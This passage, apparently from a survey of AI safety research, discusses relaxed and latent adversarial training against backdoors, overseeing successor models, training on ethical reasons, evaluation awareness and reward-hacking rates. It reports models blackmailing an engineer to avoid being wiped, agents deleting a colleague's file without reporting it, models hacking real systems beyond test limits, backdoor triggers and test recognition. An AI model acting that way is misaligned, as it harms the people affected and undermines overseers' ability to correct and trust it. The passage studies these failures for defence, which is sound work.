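For example, suppose one input in 10 million contains the factors of RSA-2048, and the model misbehaves on 90% of these. One input in a million is in a rare dialect, and the model misbehaves on 1% of those. If the two groups don't overlap and the model never misbehaves on other inputs, it misbehaves on one input in 10 million overall.

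| Description | Share of inputs in use | Chance of failure if it fits | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the factors | 1 in 10 million | 90% | 9 in 100 million |
| In the rare dialect | 1 in 1 million | 1% | 1 in 100 million |
| Either of these | 1.1 in 1 million | about 9.1% | 10 in 100 million |
| Any input at all | all | 10 in 100 million | 10 in 100 million |

An adversary that can't combine descriptions would report 9 in 100 million here, which is close, but in other cases it can be much further off. If a model has a thousand unrelated weaknesses that each cause one failure in a billion uses, it fails once in a million uses. A description of any single weakness would give a bound a thousand times too low.

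The bound is tight, meaning equal to the total failure rate, when the description covers every failure that can happen in use, even if it also covers harmless inputs. Hubinger gave a stricter condition, that the description should fit the failing inputs and no others, but the table's last row shows this isn't necessary.

That row also shows that a tight bound can be useless. The description "any input at all" covers every failure, but the overseer then has to estimate the total failure rate directly, which was the original problem. "An input on which the model misbehaves" is no better, because the chance of failure is then 100% by definition and all the difficulty lies in estimating how often such inputs occur. A good description splits the problem into two estimates that someone can make. For the RSA model, these are how likely the factors are to appear in use and whether the model would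 misbehave when given them.

Weighting by probability solves the problem of unfair descriptions, because the overseer should think they are very unlikely to come true. But it also makes the penalty depend heavily on the overseer's estimates. If the overseer wrongly believes that nobody will ever factor RSA-2048, the model gets almost no penalty.

Nobody can sample these inputs, so Hubinger defines the probability that the model misbehaves on them as the price the overseer would consider fair for a contract. The contract pays $1 if an input fits the description and the model misbehaves, and it refunds the full price if the input doesn't fit. For the RSA model, the fair price is 90 cents.

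### What the overseer needs to know

Hubinger's overseer is a person who can consult the model while answering questions about it. Researchers call this *amplification*, and they hope that the person and the model together are more capable than the model alone. Let *ε* be the highest tolerable probability of unacceptable behaviour in use. Even with a well-meaning overseer, the scheme works only under these conditions:

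1. When the overseer puts the probability below *ε*, it really is below *ε*.
2. If a model's probability is above *ε*, some description would convince the overseer of this.
3. The adversary can find that description without too much difficulty.
4. Developers can find, without too much difficulty, a model that the overseer confidently puts below *ε*.

Catching bad models is easier than it sounds, because the overseer can withhold approval without proving that a model is dangerous. It can wait until it understands the model well enough that it would have noticed any danger.

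The drawback is that a good model then needs the overseer's approval, which it can't get through good behaviour alone because the RSA model behaves just as well. The overseer has to see from the model's internals how it would act on inputs that nobody can produce. Hubinger considers the existence of a capable model this transparent the most critical condition. He expects most of the scheme to work if such a model exists and gives it little chance otherwise.

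He lists three ways to make a model more transparent: inspecting it after training, rewarding transparency during training, and choosing a design that is easier to understand. He expects developers to need some combination of them. The overseer would want to learn which factors most influence the model's decisions and, if the model searches among possible plans, how it ranks those plans.

The overseer also has to make accurate predictions about inputs it can't practise on. Hubinger argues that this may be feasible because the overseer only needs to consider conditions that the model can test for, since no others can affect the model's behaviour. With the model's help, the overseer should know about all of these conditions.

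The last step is doubtful because a model's answers may leave out much of what its parameters encode, just as people often have habits they can't describe. Hubinger himself concludes that the overseer needs to know more about the model than the model does. The overseer also needs to foresee changes, since a model that is harmless today might begin to deceive people once it has more time to think or more information about its situation.

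### Overseeing a successor

There is an obvious problem with an overseer that consults the model it is judging. If the model is deceptive, its advice may be deceptive too. Hubinger's solution is to consult an earlier version that developers already trust. Suppose it takes at least *r* training steps to get from an acceptable version to one that could deceive an overseer using that version. Developers could then proceed as follows:

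1. Start with a trusted version and train it for *r* − 1 steps, saving every version along the way.
2. Have an overseer that consults the trusted version examine the newest one.
3. If the newest version is unacceptable, use a binary search to find where the trouble began, go back to the version just before that, and train differently from there.
4. If the newest version is acceptable, make it the trusted version and repeat.

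A binary search tests the middle version, discards the half that can't contain the starting point, and continues with the other half. With *r* = 1,000, it takes about 10 checks instead of 999.

But this assumes that unacceptable behaviour persists once it has begun. In the Llama experiments described earlier, a backdoor sometimes disappeared and came back during a single training run. A check while it was absent would have found nothing wrong. Checking every version would avoid this but require about a hundred times the resources.

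Finding *r*, the time a model needs to become able to deceive its overseer, would be harder because nobody knows how to measure it. A model that suddenly gained a new ability might also need far fewer steps than its predecessors. Small risks also add up over a long chain. If each new trusted version had an independent 0.1% chance of being deceptive without the overseer noticing, there would be a 63% chance of at least one such mistake in 1,000 handovers.

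Christiano warned of another risk, that many rounds of training on the overseer's findings could remove the failures people can understand and leave the ones they can't. He thought that if developers had any doubts about their methods, they should treat a single potential catastrophe seen inside a model as a near miss and seriously rework the project, instead of training the problem away and carrying on.

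### Where a competent failure would have to hide

The overseer's task may be more manageable than searching every possible input. Christiano argues that malign failures must use machinery that was already active in training, which gives the overseer a place to look. His argument requires only that whatever makes a model intelligent does something on training inputs, not that models cope badly with new situations.

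The RSA model fits this description. It checks every training input for the factors and never finds them, and any planning skills it would use to do harm are ones it also uses on ordinary tasks. An overseer who understood the model's activity on ordinary data could therefore notice the check without knowing the factors.

Christiano illustrates this with aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The humans solve every problem they get, so tests of their behaviour reveal nothing wrong. But perhaps they cooperate only because they believe they would otherwise die, and would act very differently if they saw a chance to escape. Aliens who could read their minds might discover this while the humans were working as usual, before any chance to escape arose.

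Still, the argument narrows the search but doesn't guarantee that it will succeed. The harmful behaviour has to be intelligent, but the mechanism that triggers it can be as simple as comparing two numbers, so it could be easy to overlook among billions of parameters. Even if the mechanism runs on every input, the overseer's tools may not present it in a form that people understand. For some specially constructed networks, the proofs mentioned earlier rule out any efficient way of finding it.

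### Disturbing the model's internal activations

In *latent adversarial training*, the version of relaxed adversarial training that researchers have tested most, the adversary changes the model's internal activations directly. This doesn't require anyone to understand the model.

Suppose the RSA model has an activation *s* that is 1 when the input contains the factors and 0 otherwise, and that it misbehaves whenever *s* is above 0.5. An adversary that can choose only inputs cannot raise *s*, but one that can alter activations can add 0.6 to it. The rest of the model then runs as though the factors were present, so the misbehaviour appears in training, where it can lower the model's score. The adversary doesn't need to know what *s* represents, because it can find the change by trial and error.

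To write this as a formula, split the model at one of its layers. Let *f* be the part that turns an input into activations and *g* the part that turns activations into an output. Let *xᵢ* be a training input and *yᵢ* the desired output, and let *L* be the *loss*, which measures how far the actual output is from the desired one. Ordinary adversarial training adjusts the model's parameters *θ* to achieve

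min over *θ* of Σ*ᵢ* max over ‖*δᵢ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*g*(*f*(*xᵢ* + *δᵢ*)), *yᵢ*).

Here *δᵢ* is the adversary's change to the input and *ε* is now the limit on its size. The adversary tries to make the loss as large as possible, and training tries to make that largest loss small. Latent adversarial training moves *δᵢ* from the input to the activations:

min over *θ* of Σ*ᵢ* max over ‖*δᵢ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*g*(*f*(*xᵢ*) + *δᵢ*), *yᵢ*).

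In practice, the computer calculates which small change to *δᵢ* would increase the loss fastest, makes that change, and shrinks *δᵢ* if it exceeds the limit. It repeats this several times, then adjusts *θ* to reduce the loss under the resulting disturbance.

The adversary in latent adversarial training is a simple calculation, so developers don't have to worry that it will deceive them. But the method also drops the part of Hubinger's formula that measures how likely a failure is, so developers don't know how often a model that withstands every disturbance of size *ε* will fail in use.

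### Tests on images and injury text

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested whether latent adversarial training helps against failures that developers don't know about. They planted backdoors in several models, then trained them on clean data using latent adversarial training, ordinary adversarial training, or random disturbances of the activations. They then tested the models with the backdoor triggers and with some attacks that were not used in training.

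The image model had eight backdoors, four triggered by a small patch added to a picture and four by a natural feature that some pictures already contained. For the injury task, Casper and colleagues trained a classifier on Redwood's original snippets and inserted backdoors by repeating eight mislabelled examples 250 times each. The unfamiliar attacks were the ones Redwood's contractors had written.

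Making a model more robust often makes it less accurate on ordinary data. Casper and colleagues therefore ran each method with several values of *ε* and plotted the best combinations of accuracy and robustness as a curve. The table shows how much larger the area under this curve was with latent adversarial training than with ordinary adversarial training.

| Model | Test | Advantage of latent adversarial training |
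|---|---|---|
| Images | 18 unfamiliar attacks | 68% |
| Images | Patch backdoors | 68% |
| Images | Natural-feature backdoors | 1.5% |
| Injury text | Contractors' attacks | 1.1% |
| Injury text | Backdoors | 1.0% |

An advantage of 68% means that the area grew by 68% more. This is a substantial gain, but it doesn't measure the share of failures that disappeared or the failure rate that remains. The other advantages are very small. For backdoors that use natural features, one likely reason is that clean pictures contain the same features with correct labels, so any further training would weaken the backdoors.

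The comparison was also different for text, because words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can. Casper and colleagues instead let the "ordinary" adversary change the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. That is already a mild form of latent adversarial training, which may explain why changing values a few layers deeper made little difference.

Their third task was text generation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a mixture of desirable and undesirable text, planted backdoors that made eight keywords set off nonsense replies, and then trained it on desirable text only. They did this with two collections of text. Latent adversarial training removed the backdoors better than ordinary adversarial training with one collection but worse with the other, although the keywords were the same.

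With some settings, all three methods, including random disturbances, strengthened a backdoor in the text generator, as adversarial training had apparently done in *Sleeper Agents*. Most versions of the image model trained against small pixel changes became more vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

Developers have to choose the method's settings, including which layer the adversary disturbs. Casper and colleagues found the method sensitive to this choice, and they picked a layer by trying several and comparing accuracy and robustness. A developer can do the same with known attacks, but can't measure robustness to the unknown failure that the method is supposed to prevent. The layer that works best against known attacks may work poorly against that failure.

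### Aiming at a known kind of harm

The adversary in those experiments tried to make the model wrong in any way it could. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave it a particular target. For each prompt *xᵢ* they had a harmless answer *yᵢ* and a harmful one *ỹᵢ*. The adversary looked for the disturbance that made the harmful answer most likely,

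min over ‖*δᵢ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*g*(*f*(*xᵢ*) + *δᵢ*), *ỹᵢ*),

and the model learned to give the harmless answer anyway. A developer can do this without knowing what might trigger the harm, but has to know roughly what the harm would look like.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested latent adversarial training on five models in which other researchers had planted backdoors. Each model gave harmful answers when a prompt contained a secret keyword. They trained the models to prefer harmless answers, with and without the latent adversary, and never used the keywords. They took their examples of harmful answers from a separate collection of text, to represent a developer with only a vague idea of the hidden behaviour.

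A separate model scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. These are the results for four of the backdoors:

| Trigger | With trigger, before | With trigger, ordinary training | With trigger, latent adversary | Without trigger, latent adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| "SpyL4bb" | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
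| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The latent adversary made a large difference in every case. Ordinary training did much less, and in the fifth model it strengthened the backdoor. The latent adversary lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by less than one percentage point.

Sheshadri and colleagues go too far in suggesting that their method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*, because the triggers still had an effect after treatment. "ILoveAppleJuice" originally lowered the score by about 8 points, from 3.4 to −4.6, and afterwards it still lowered it by about 4. For the other three triggers in the table, between 11% and 13% of the original effect remained. All the models also had fewer than 10 billion parameters, whereas Anthropic's backdoors were most persistent in its largest models.

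The method also made models harder to jailbreak. In a test on Llama 3, attackers wrote the beginning of a harmful answer and let the model continue. This worked 49% of the time on the original model, 14% after ordinary refusal training, and 7% after training that included a latent adversary. On nearly every measure, the method did at least as well on Llama 2 as a form of adversarial training that searches for actual attack texts, and it used less than 1/700 of the computation.

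Another experiment raises doubts about how much of the dangerous behaviour was gone. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to forget hazardous knowledge about biology and hacking, then retrained them repeatedly on two examples of the forbidden material. This retraining closed 75% of the gap between the treated model and the original when the models had been trained to forget without a latent adversary, and 60% when they had been trained with one. The latent adversary made the knowledge somewhat harder to recover, but much of it was evidently still there.

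### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later research found that latent adversarial training can create a new weakness. Language models represent the decision to refuse a request largely as a single direction in their activations, and an attacker who can edit the activations can stop the refusals by removing that direction. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas and Petrova, 2025) tested this attack on a version of Llama 2. After latent adversarial training, the model resisted the attack better than conventionally trained models when the direction was calculated from a different model. But it was more vulnerable than they were when the attack used its own direction, because the training had concentrated refusal in fewer dimensions.

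This matters for a model that anyone can download, but it may not matter much for a company that keeps its model's parameters secret, because outsiders can't edit the activations.

Other researchers have tried to use known backdoors to remove unknown ones, as in the money-transfer experiments described earlier. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that such a method reduced the average success rate of triggers to 5.9%, 2.9% and 4.4% in three language models. The triggers ranged from a single word to a paragraph. These rates would be low if the failure were minor, but someone who knew the trigger could keep trying it.

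*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) tests this more directly by training models with eight backdoors to ignore some triggers, then checking what happens to the others. It compares these models with ones trained on the same sort of text without any triggers. This control is valuable because further training can weaken a backdoor even if it isn't designed to.

Much of the field still works on the easier problem. For instance, the method in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes that the defender knows the trigger and can insert it into any prompt. It can help repair a model after someone has found a backdoor, but it would not help with the RSA model.

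### Too much freedom or too little

Latent adversarial training can find failures that no available input would reveal, because the adversary isn't limited to activations that real inputs cause. Casper and colleagues point out that many internal states don't correspond to any input. Training on states that will never occur may waste effort and reduce the model's ability. A real failure may also lie in a state outside the adversary's limits. If the limit on changes to *s* in the RSA model were 0.3, the adversary could never push *s* past 0.5, and the model would pass.

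Raising the limit doesn't solve this. With no limit, the adversary could overwrite the activations just before the output and make any model produce anything. Even a much lower limit can be too high. Suppose two prompts need different answers, such as a question about how vaccines work and a request for help spreading a virus, and their activations are a distance *d* apart. If the limit *ε* is at least *d*/2, the adversary can move both to the midpoint between them. The model would then have to give two different answers from identical activations, which is impossible.

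So *ε* has to stay below *d*/2. But *ε* has to be at least *t* for training to expose a dangerous state at a distance *t* from the nearest training example. If *d* = 4 and *t* = 3, no value of *ε* works. Training can move the two prompts' activations further apart, but it may also move the dangerous state, and nobody knows where that state is.

Researchers therefore choose the limit by experiment. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which uses latent adversarial training as a baseline, allows disturbances with a length of up to 6 at four points in the model. It isn't obvious what a length of 6 means in terms of situations the model might meet, so the limit is hard to turn into a claim about safety. The adversary may also miss the worst disturbance within the limit, since it takes only 16 steps towards it in that set-up.

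Restricting the adversary to realistic activations is also risky. Casper and colleagues kept disturbed activations between the lowest and highest values anywhere in the layer for the current batch. Using a separate range for each activation would have been more realistic, but because *s* is always 0 in training, separate ranges would have stopped the adversary from changing *s* and so protected the backdoor.

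Sheshadri and colleagues manually found a jailbreak for their own Llama 3 model, which had become quite resistant to automated attacks. The model explained how to make a Molotov cocktail to someone who claimed to be learning about the twentieth century at school. It is unclear from this jailbreak whether the adversary never reached the activations that the request causes, or reached them but training didn't fix the problem.

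## Training models on the reasons for good behaviour

Adversarial training can correct only the failures an adversary manages to provoke. Some developers therefore also teach a model why certain actions are wrong, hoping it will apply those reasons in situations nobody thought of. A model that has learned only not to blackmail people might still forge a memo. If it has also learned not to harm people for its own ends, it should refuse to do that too, even if its training data contained no forgery.

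A model's answers in training don't show whether it has learned the reasons for good behaviour because, as with backdoors, more than one rule can fit all the examples. If every example shows an AI system declining to blackmail an engineer, the model may have learned "don't coerce people" or only "behave well in scenes like this one".

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published a study of this approach. They trained models to reason from a written specification that prohibited covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user, then tested them in environments not used in training. Covert actions became much rarer, but some serious ones remained. The trained models also recognised tests more often, and models that recognised a test behaved better. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement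 would disappear in real use.

### Advice about other people's dilemmas

Anthropic found in 2025 that models from several companies sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, the model worked as an agent that read a company's emails. Some models blackmailed an employee called Kyle after learning that he was about to have them wiped and that he was having an affair.

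In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model misbehaved in three tests that gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Its average rate at the start was 22%.

The researchers began by training on cases like the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI system has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the system behaved well. Training on these cut the rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated new answers under an extra instruction, for example to think carefully about the role of AI and act openly, and removed the instruction before training. The AI system in the new transcripts still behaved well, but it often discussed the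 ethics of its choice too. Training on these transcripts cut the rate to about 3%.

In the most efficient training data, a user asks for advice about a dilemma of their own, in which they could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The data contained no misbehaving AI systems and no tools. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

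| Extra training data | Size in tokens (word fragments) | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with ethical discussion | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, but more of it | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | – | 19% |

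Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much data resembling the test. As the last row shows, conversations about ethical dilemmas had almost no effect when the answers were first drafts, so the subject matter can't explain the improvement.

A model can score low on the three tests and still misbehave elsewhere, so Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, and the model trained on advice did best. Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on cases like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods.

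Besides being inefficient, training directly on a test therefore lowers the score that developers could have used to detect a broader problem. Similarly, adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* removed the stray hostile answers but left the backdoor.

Generalizing from advice to action is impressive, but the two are more alike than they may seem. In both the advice and the tests, someone can reach a goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. They differ in who faces the temptation and whether the model can act on it. A catastrophe might involve a kind of dilemma that appears in neither the advice nor the tests.

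### Why reasons might carry over

Kutasov and colleagues think the original blackmail came from a gap in safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations without tool use. In their view, when the model was given dramatic emails and the power to act, it fell back on what it had learned from internet text, including science fiction about AI systems that turn on people. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI system in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

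If that is right, changing the model's expectations about AI systems should help, even without examples of what to do in a dilemma. The researchers trained models on invented documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. After training on a large collection of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

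Explanations may also help because training on an example makes every word of the answer more likely. A model can learn to answer only "I'll carry on with the task" without learning what was wrong with the alternative. But if the answer explains that the threat would violate Kyle's privacy and that the company is entitled to replace its software, the model has to learn to bring up those considerations, which also apply to many situations that don't involve Kyle.

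The experiments support this account but don't rule out others. The extra instructions that produced more ethical discussion also told the model to be open and to leave final decisions to people, so they may have changed what it did as well as how it explained itself. The final rewrite of the advice could also have changed the recommendations, not just the reasons. A better experiment would keep each recommendation fixed and remove the explanation or replace it with a bad one. If the model improved just as much, the reasons would not explain the improvement.

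Another warning sign would be a model that can recite the principles but doesn't apply them. Kutasov and colleagues found that models which remembered more of the constitution also blackmailed less, which is evidence that they weren't only reciting it. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Some of what they learned may be knowledge about a character called Claude, which they don't always apply to themselves. A model with a hidden trigger could also give excellent advice until the trigger appeared.

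### How far the training carries

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports much less encouraging results from training on documents. A model trained on documents about badly behaved AI systems behaved worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. In more realistic tests of conversations and agents, it made no substantial difference whether the documents described good or bad behaviour.

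Anthropic, by contrast, found that the benefits of its documents survived reinforcement learning and grew. The two results are compatible, because Anthropic's follow-up training used tasks chosen to make the model less harmful. That training had the same aim as the documents, while training in reasoning mostly rewards correct answers. The two studies also used different documents and models. A developer would need to know whether the benefits survive long training on coding and research, where a model may get more reward by cutting corners, but Anthropic's experiment didn't test that.

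By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, was pessimistic about alignment training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that such training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is partly consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, which reports the same problem in training on cases like the test. The two differ on how much better training on reasons works, and Lindsey was writing seven months later, with experience of newer models.

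Some of that experience was bad. Lindsey mentions hacking directed at real people and systems, and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, after an error in the test set-up gave them internet access. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during another test. The testers had turned off the models' hacking safeguards, so the incidents don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

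The causes are more worrying. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) cites poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The blackmail tests were designed to measure a similar willingness. In May, Anthropic had said that it used its new training methods on every model released since Claude Opus 4.5. If Mythos 5 received similar training, what it learned about situations involving emails and engineers didn't fully carry over to a hacking exercise.

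Some evidence is encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods for ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in audits with long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

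These fixes carried over from one measure of a problem to another. This matters because a fix for deception that works on only one benchmark would be of little use. But the agents could compare methods only because somebody had already described each problem and built a benchmark for it, and there may be no such benchmark for a catastrophe that has never occurred.

### Good behaviour that depends on recognising a test

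*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0% when Anthropic ran its usual tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* gives a less encouraging explanation than successful training, which is that the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*.

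This was also the model trained on cases resembling the blackmail tests. Thousands of invented scenes that include a tempting crime may teach a model to resist temptation, but they also show it what such tests look like.

A simple calculation shows how much this can distort a result. Let *a* be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test. Let *k* be its rate of misbehaviour when it does, and *u* the rate when it doesn't. The measured rate is

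*a* · *k* + (1 − *a*) · *u*.

Suppose the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 20% of tests, the measured rate is 8%. If further training raises recognition to 90%, the measured rate drops to 1%, even though the model still misbehaves 10% of the time in real use.

A test can also overstate how dangerous a model is. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude Sonnet 4 treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story. A model that misbehaves because it takes a scenario for fiction may behave better in a real office.

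Auditors could try to correct for models recognising tests by counting how often a model writes that it suspects one, but the count will be too low if the model can suspect a test without writing so. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one model to describe Claude's internal activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. A description that allows an accurate reconstruction must contain real information about the activations. The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude believed it was in a test and didn't mention it.

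A more direct method is to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested and see how its behaviour changes. Lindsey's team at Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by altering its activations. In the formula, this pushes *a* towards zero, so the measured rate approaches *u*. The method depends on how well researchers know where the model represents its suspicion. Altering activations can also disrupt behaviour in other ways, so a fair comparison needs a control with an unrelated change of the same size.

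Making tests resemble real work avoids some of these problems. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its staff. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still lists evaluation awareness as a limit on what its alignment tests show about generalisation.

*Teaching Claude Why* used two models that finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so neither could have read about it. They could still have worked out that the scene was artificial from the convenient affair and the AI's imminent wipe.

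### Today's failure rates and the rate a catastrophe requires

Even if every model behaved in real use as it does in tests, the measured rates of bad behaviour would be far too high for catastrophes. Gray Swan, a security company, began publishing independent measurements in December 2026. Its test of *reward hacking* measures how often an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. For example, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

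Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the share of runs in which a model cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the rates for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%) and the two worst models, Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where its training rewards cheating, so a good score in the blackmail tests is a poor guide to how often a model cheats.

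Deleting a colleague's file is only a nuisance, but Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that such behaviour is a bad sign for higher-stakes settings. InternetUA cites an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. Neither source provides a way to convert a cheating rate into a catastrophe rate.

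Suppose society would tolerate no more than one expected catastrophe in 100 million runs. The best model, which cheats in 0.8% of runs, would cheat 800,000 times, so at most one in 800,000 of its cheats could be catastrophic. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the limit would be one in about 63 million. The true share of cheats that are catastrophic may be that small, since most tasks give an agent no opportunity to do great harm. But then the low risk would come from the tasks, and it would rise as people gave agents more power.

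Better training could reduce the rates a lot. The advice data cut misbehaviour in the blackmail tests from 22% to about 1%, a factor of 22. Getting from 1% to one in 100 million would require a further millionfold reduction, or between four and five more improvements of the same proportion. The next one would bring the rate to about one in 2,200, where a test with a few hundred runs would usually find no failures. After that, developers couldn't tell from such tests whether their training was still helping.

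By the 3/*n* bound, even if a model passed all 54,000 of OpenAI's simulated tasks, its failure rate could still be as high as one in 18,000, which is more than 5,000 times the tolerable rate. Showing that the rate is tolerable would take either hundreds of millions of runs without a failure or a way to extrapolate from milder failures to rarer ones.

Repeating the same scenarios doesn't help much either. Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times, which shows how consistent a model is in that scenario. Suppose the 25 scenarios were a random sample of all the kinds of task an agent might get, and a model always cheated in a share *s* of those kinds and never in the rest. The chance that it cheated in none of the 25 scenarios would be (1 − *s*)²⁵, however often the testers repeated them. A model that always cheated in one kind of task out of nine (about 11%) would still have about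 a 5% chance of a perfect score.

A test can also include the right kind of task but leave out the circumstances that matter. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six advanced models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated if the teammate's work had been accepted. Agents also cheated again on a new problem with no cheating in view. The rate was 70% among those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

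## Agents that act on pessimistic estimates or ask for help

An agent can learn from its training data which actions are untried, even though it can't learn which of those would be catastrophic. A *conservative objective* uses this information by giving low value to actions whose consequences are uncertain. An agent with this objective may avoid a catastrophe without having seen one, but it will also avoid many harmless new actions.

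### Conservative Q-learning

The simplest version of the idea comes from *offline reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of earlier behaviour and can't try out actions itself. For example, a hospital might use it to learn a treatment policy from old patient files.

Many of these methods estimate a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in situation *s*. This is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its own policy, with later rewards counting slightly less. Each entry in the record gives a situation *s*, the action *a* that somebody took, the reward *r* and the next situation *s*′. Training moves *Q*(*s*, *a*) towards the target

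*r* + *γ* · *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *a*′ is the action the agent's policy would take next and *γ* is a number slightly below 1.

The action *a*′ may never appear in the record, in which case its value is a guess. Guesses can be too high or too low, but the policy picks the action with the highest estimate, so it tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. Suppose ten untried actions are all really worth 0, and their estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will then be about 1.5 on average. Training copies this error into the estimated values of earlier actions. An offline agent can't correct the estimate by trying the action, as an online agent would.

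Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a penalty to correct for this. Training now minimises

*α* · (average *Q* of the policy's actions − average *Q* of the recorded actions) + ½ · average of (*Q*(*s*, *a*) − target)²,

where *α* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the agent stores a separate estimate for every situation and action. Let *π*(*a*|*s*) be how often its policy takes an action and *b*(*a*|*s*) how often that action appears in the record. Setting the derivative to zero gives the new estimate after one round of training:

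*Q*(*s*, *a*) = target − *α* · (*π*(*a*|*s*)/*b*(*a*|*s*) − 1).

Suppose the record has action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, while the policy takes each half the time. The estimate for B then falls by 4*α*, and the estimate for A rises by about 0.44*α*. The average estimate, weighted by how often the policy takes each action, falls by about 1.8*α*.

Kumar and colleagues prove that if *α* is large enough, this average is very likely to be no higher than the policy's true value in every situation in the record. The guarantee doesn't cover each action separately, so the estimate for A may well be too high. Leaving out the second average in the penalty gives a bound for each action, but a much more pessimistic one. The proofs also assume that every action has some chance of appearing in the record, since otherwise the formula divides by zero. They apply to some kinds of neural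 network but not to deep networks in general, or to situations missing from the record.

In practice, the method reduces overestimation. On three datasets from a simulated hopping robot, its predictions were 43, 11 and 7 points below what the robot actually scored. A common alternative, training 20 networks and using the lowest of their estimates, gave predictions that were too high by about 24,000, 2,500 and 885,000 points.

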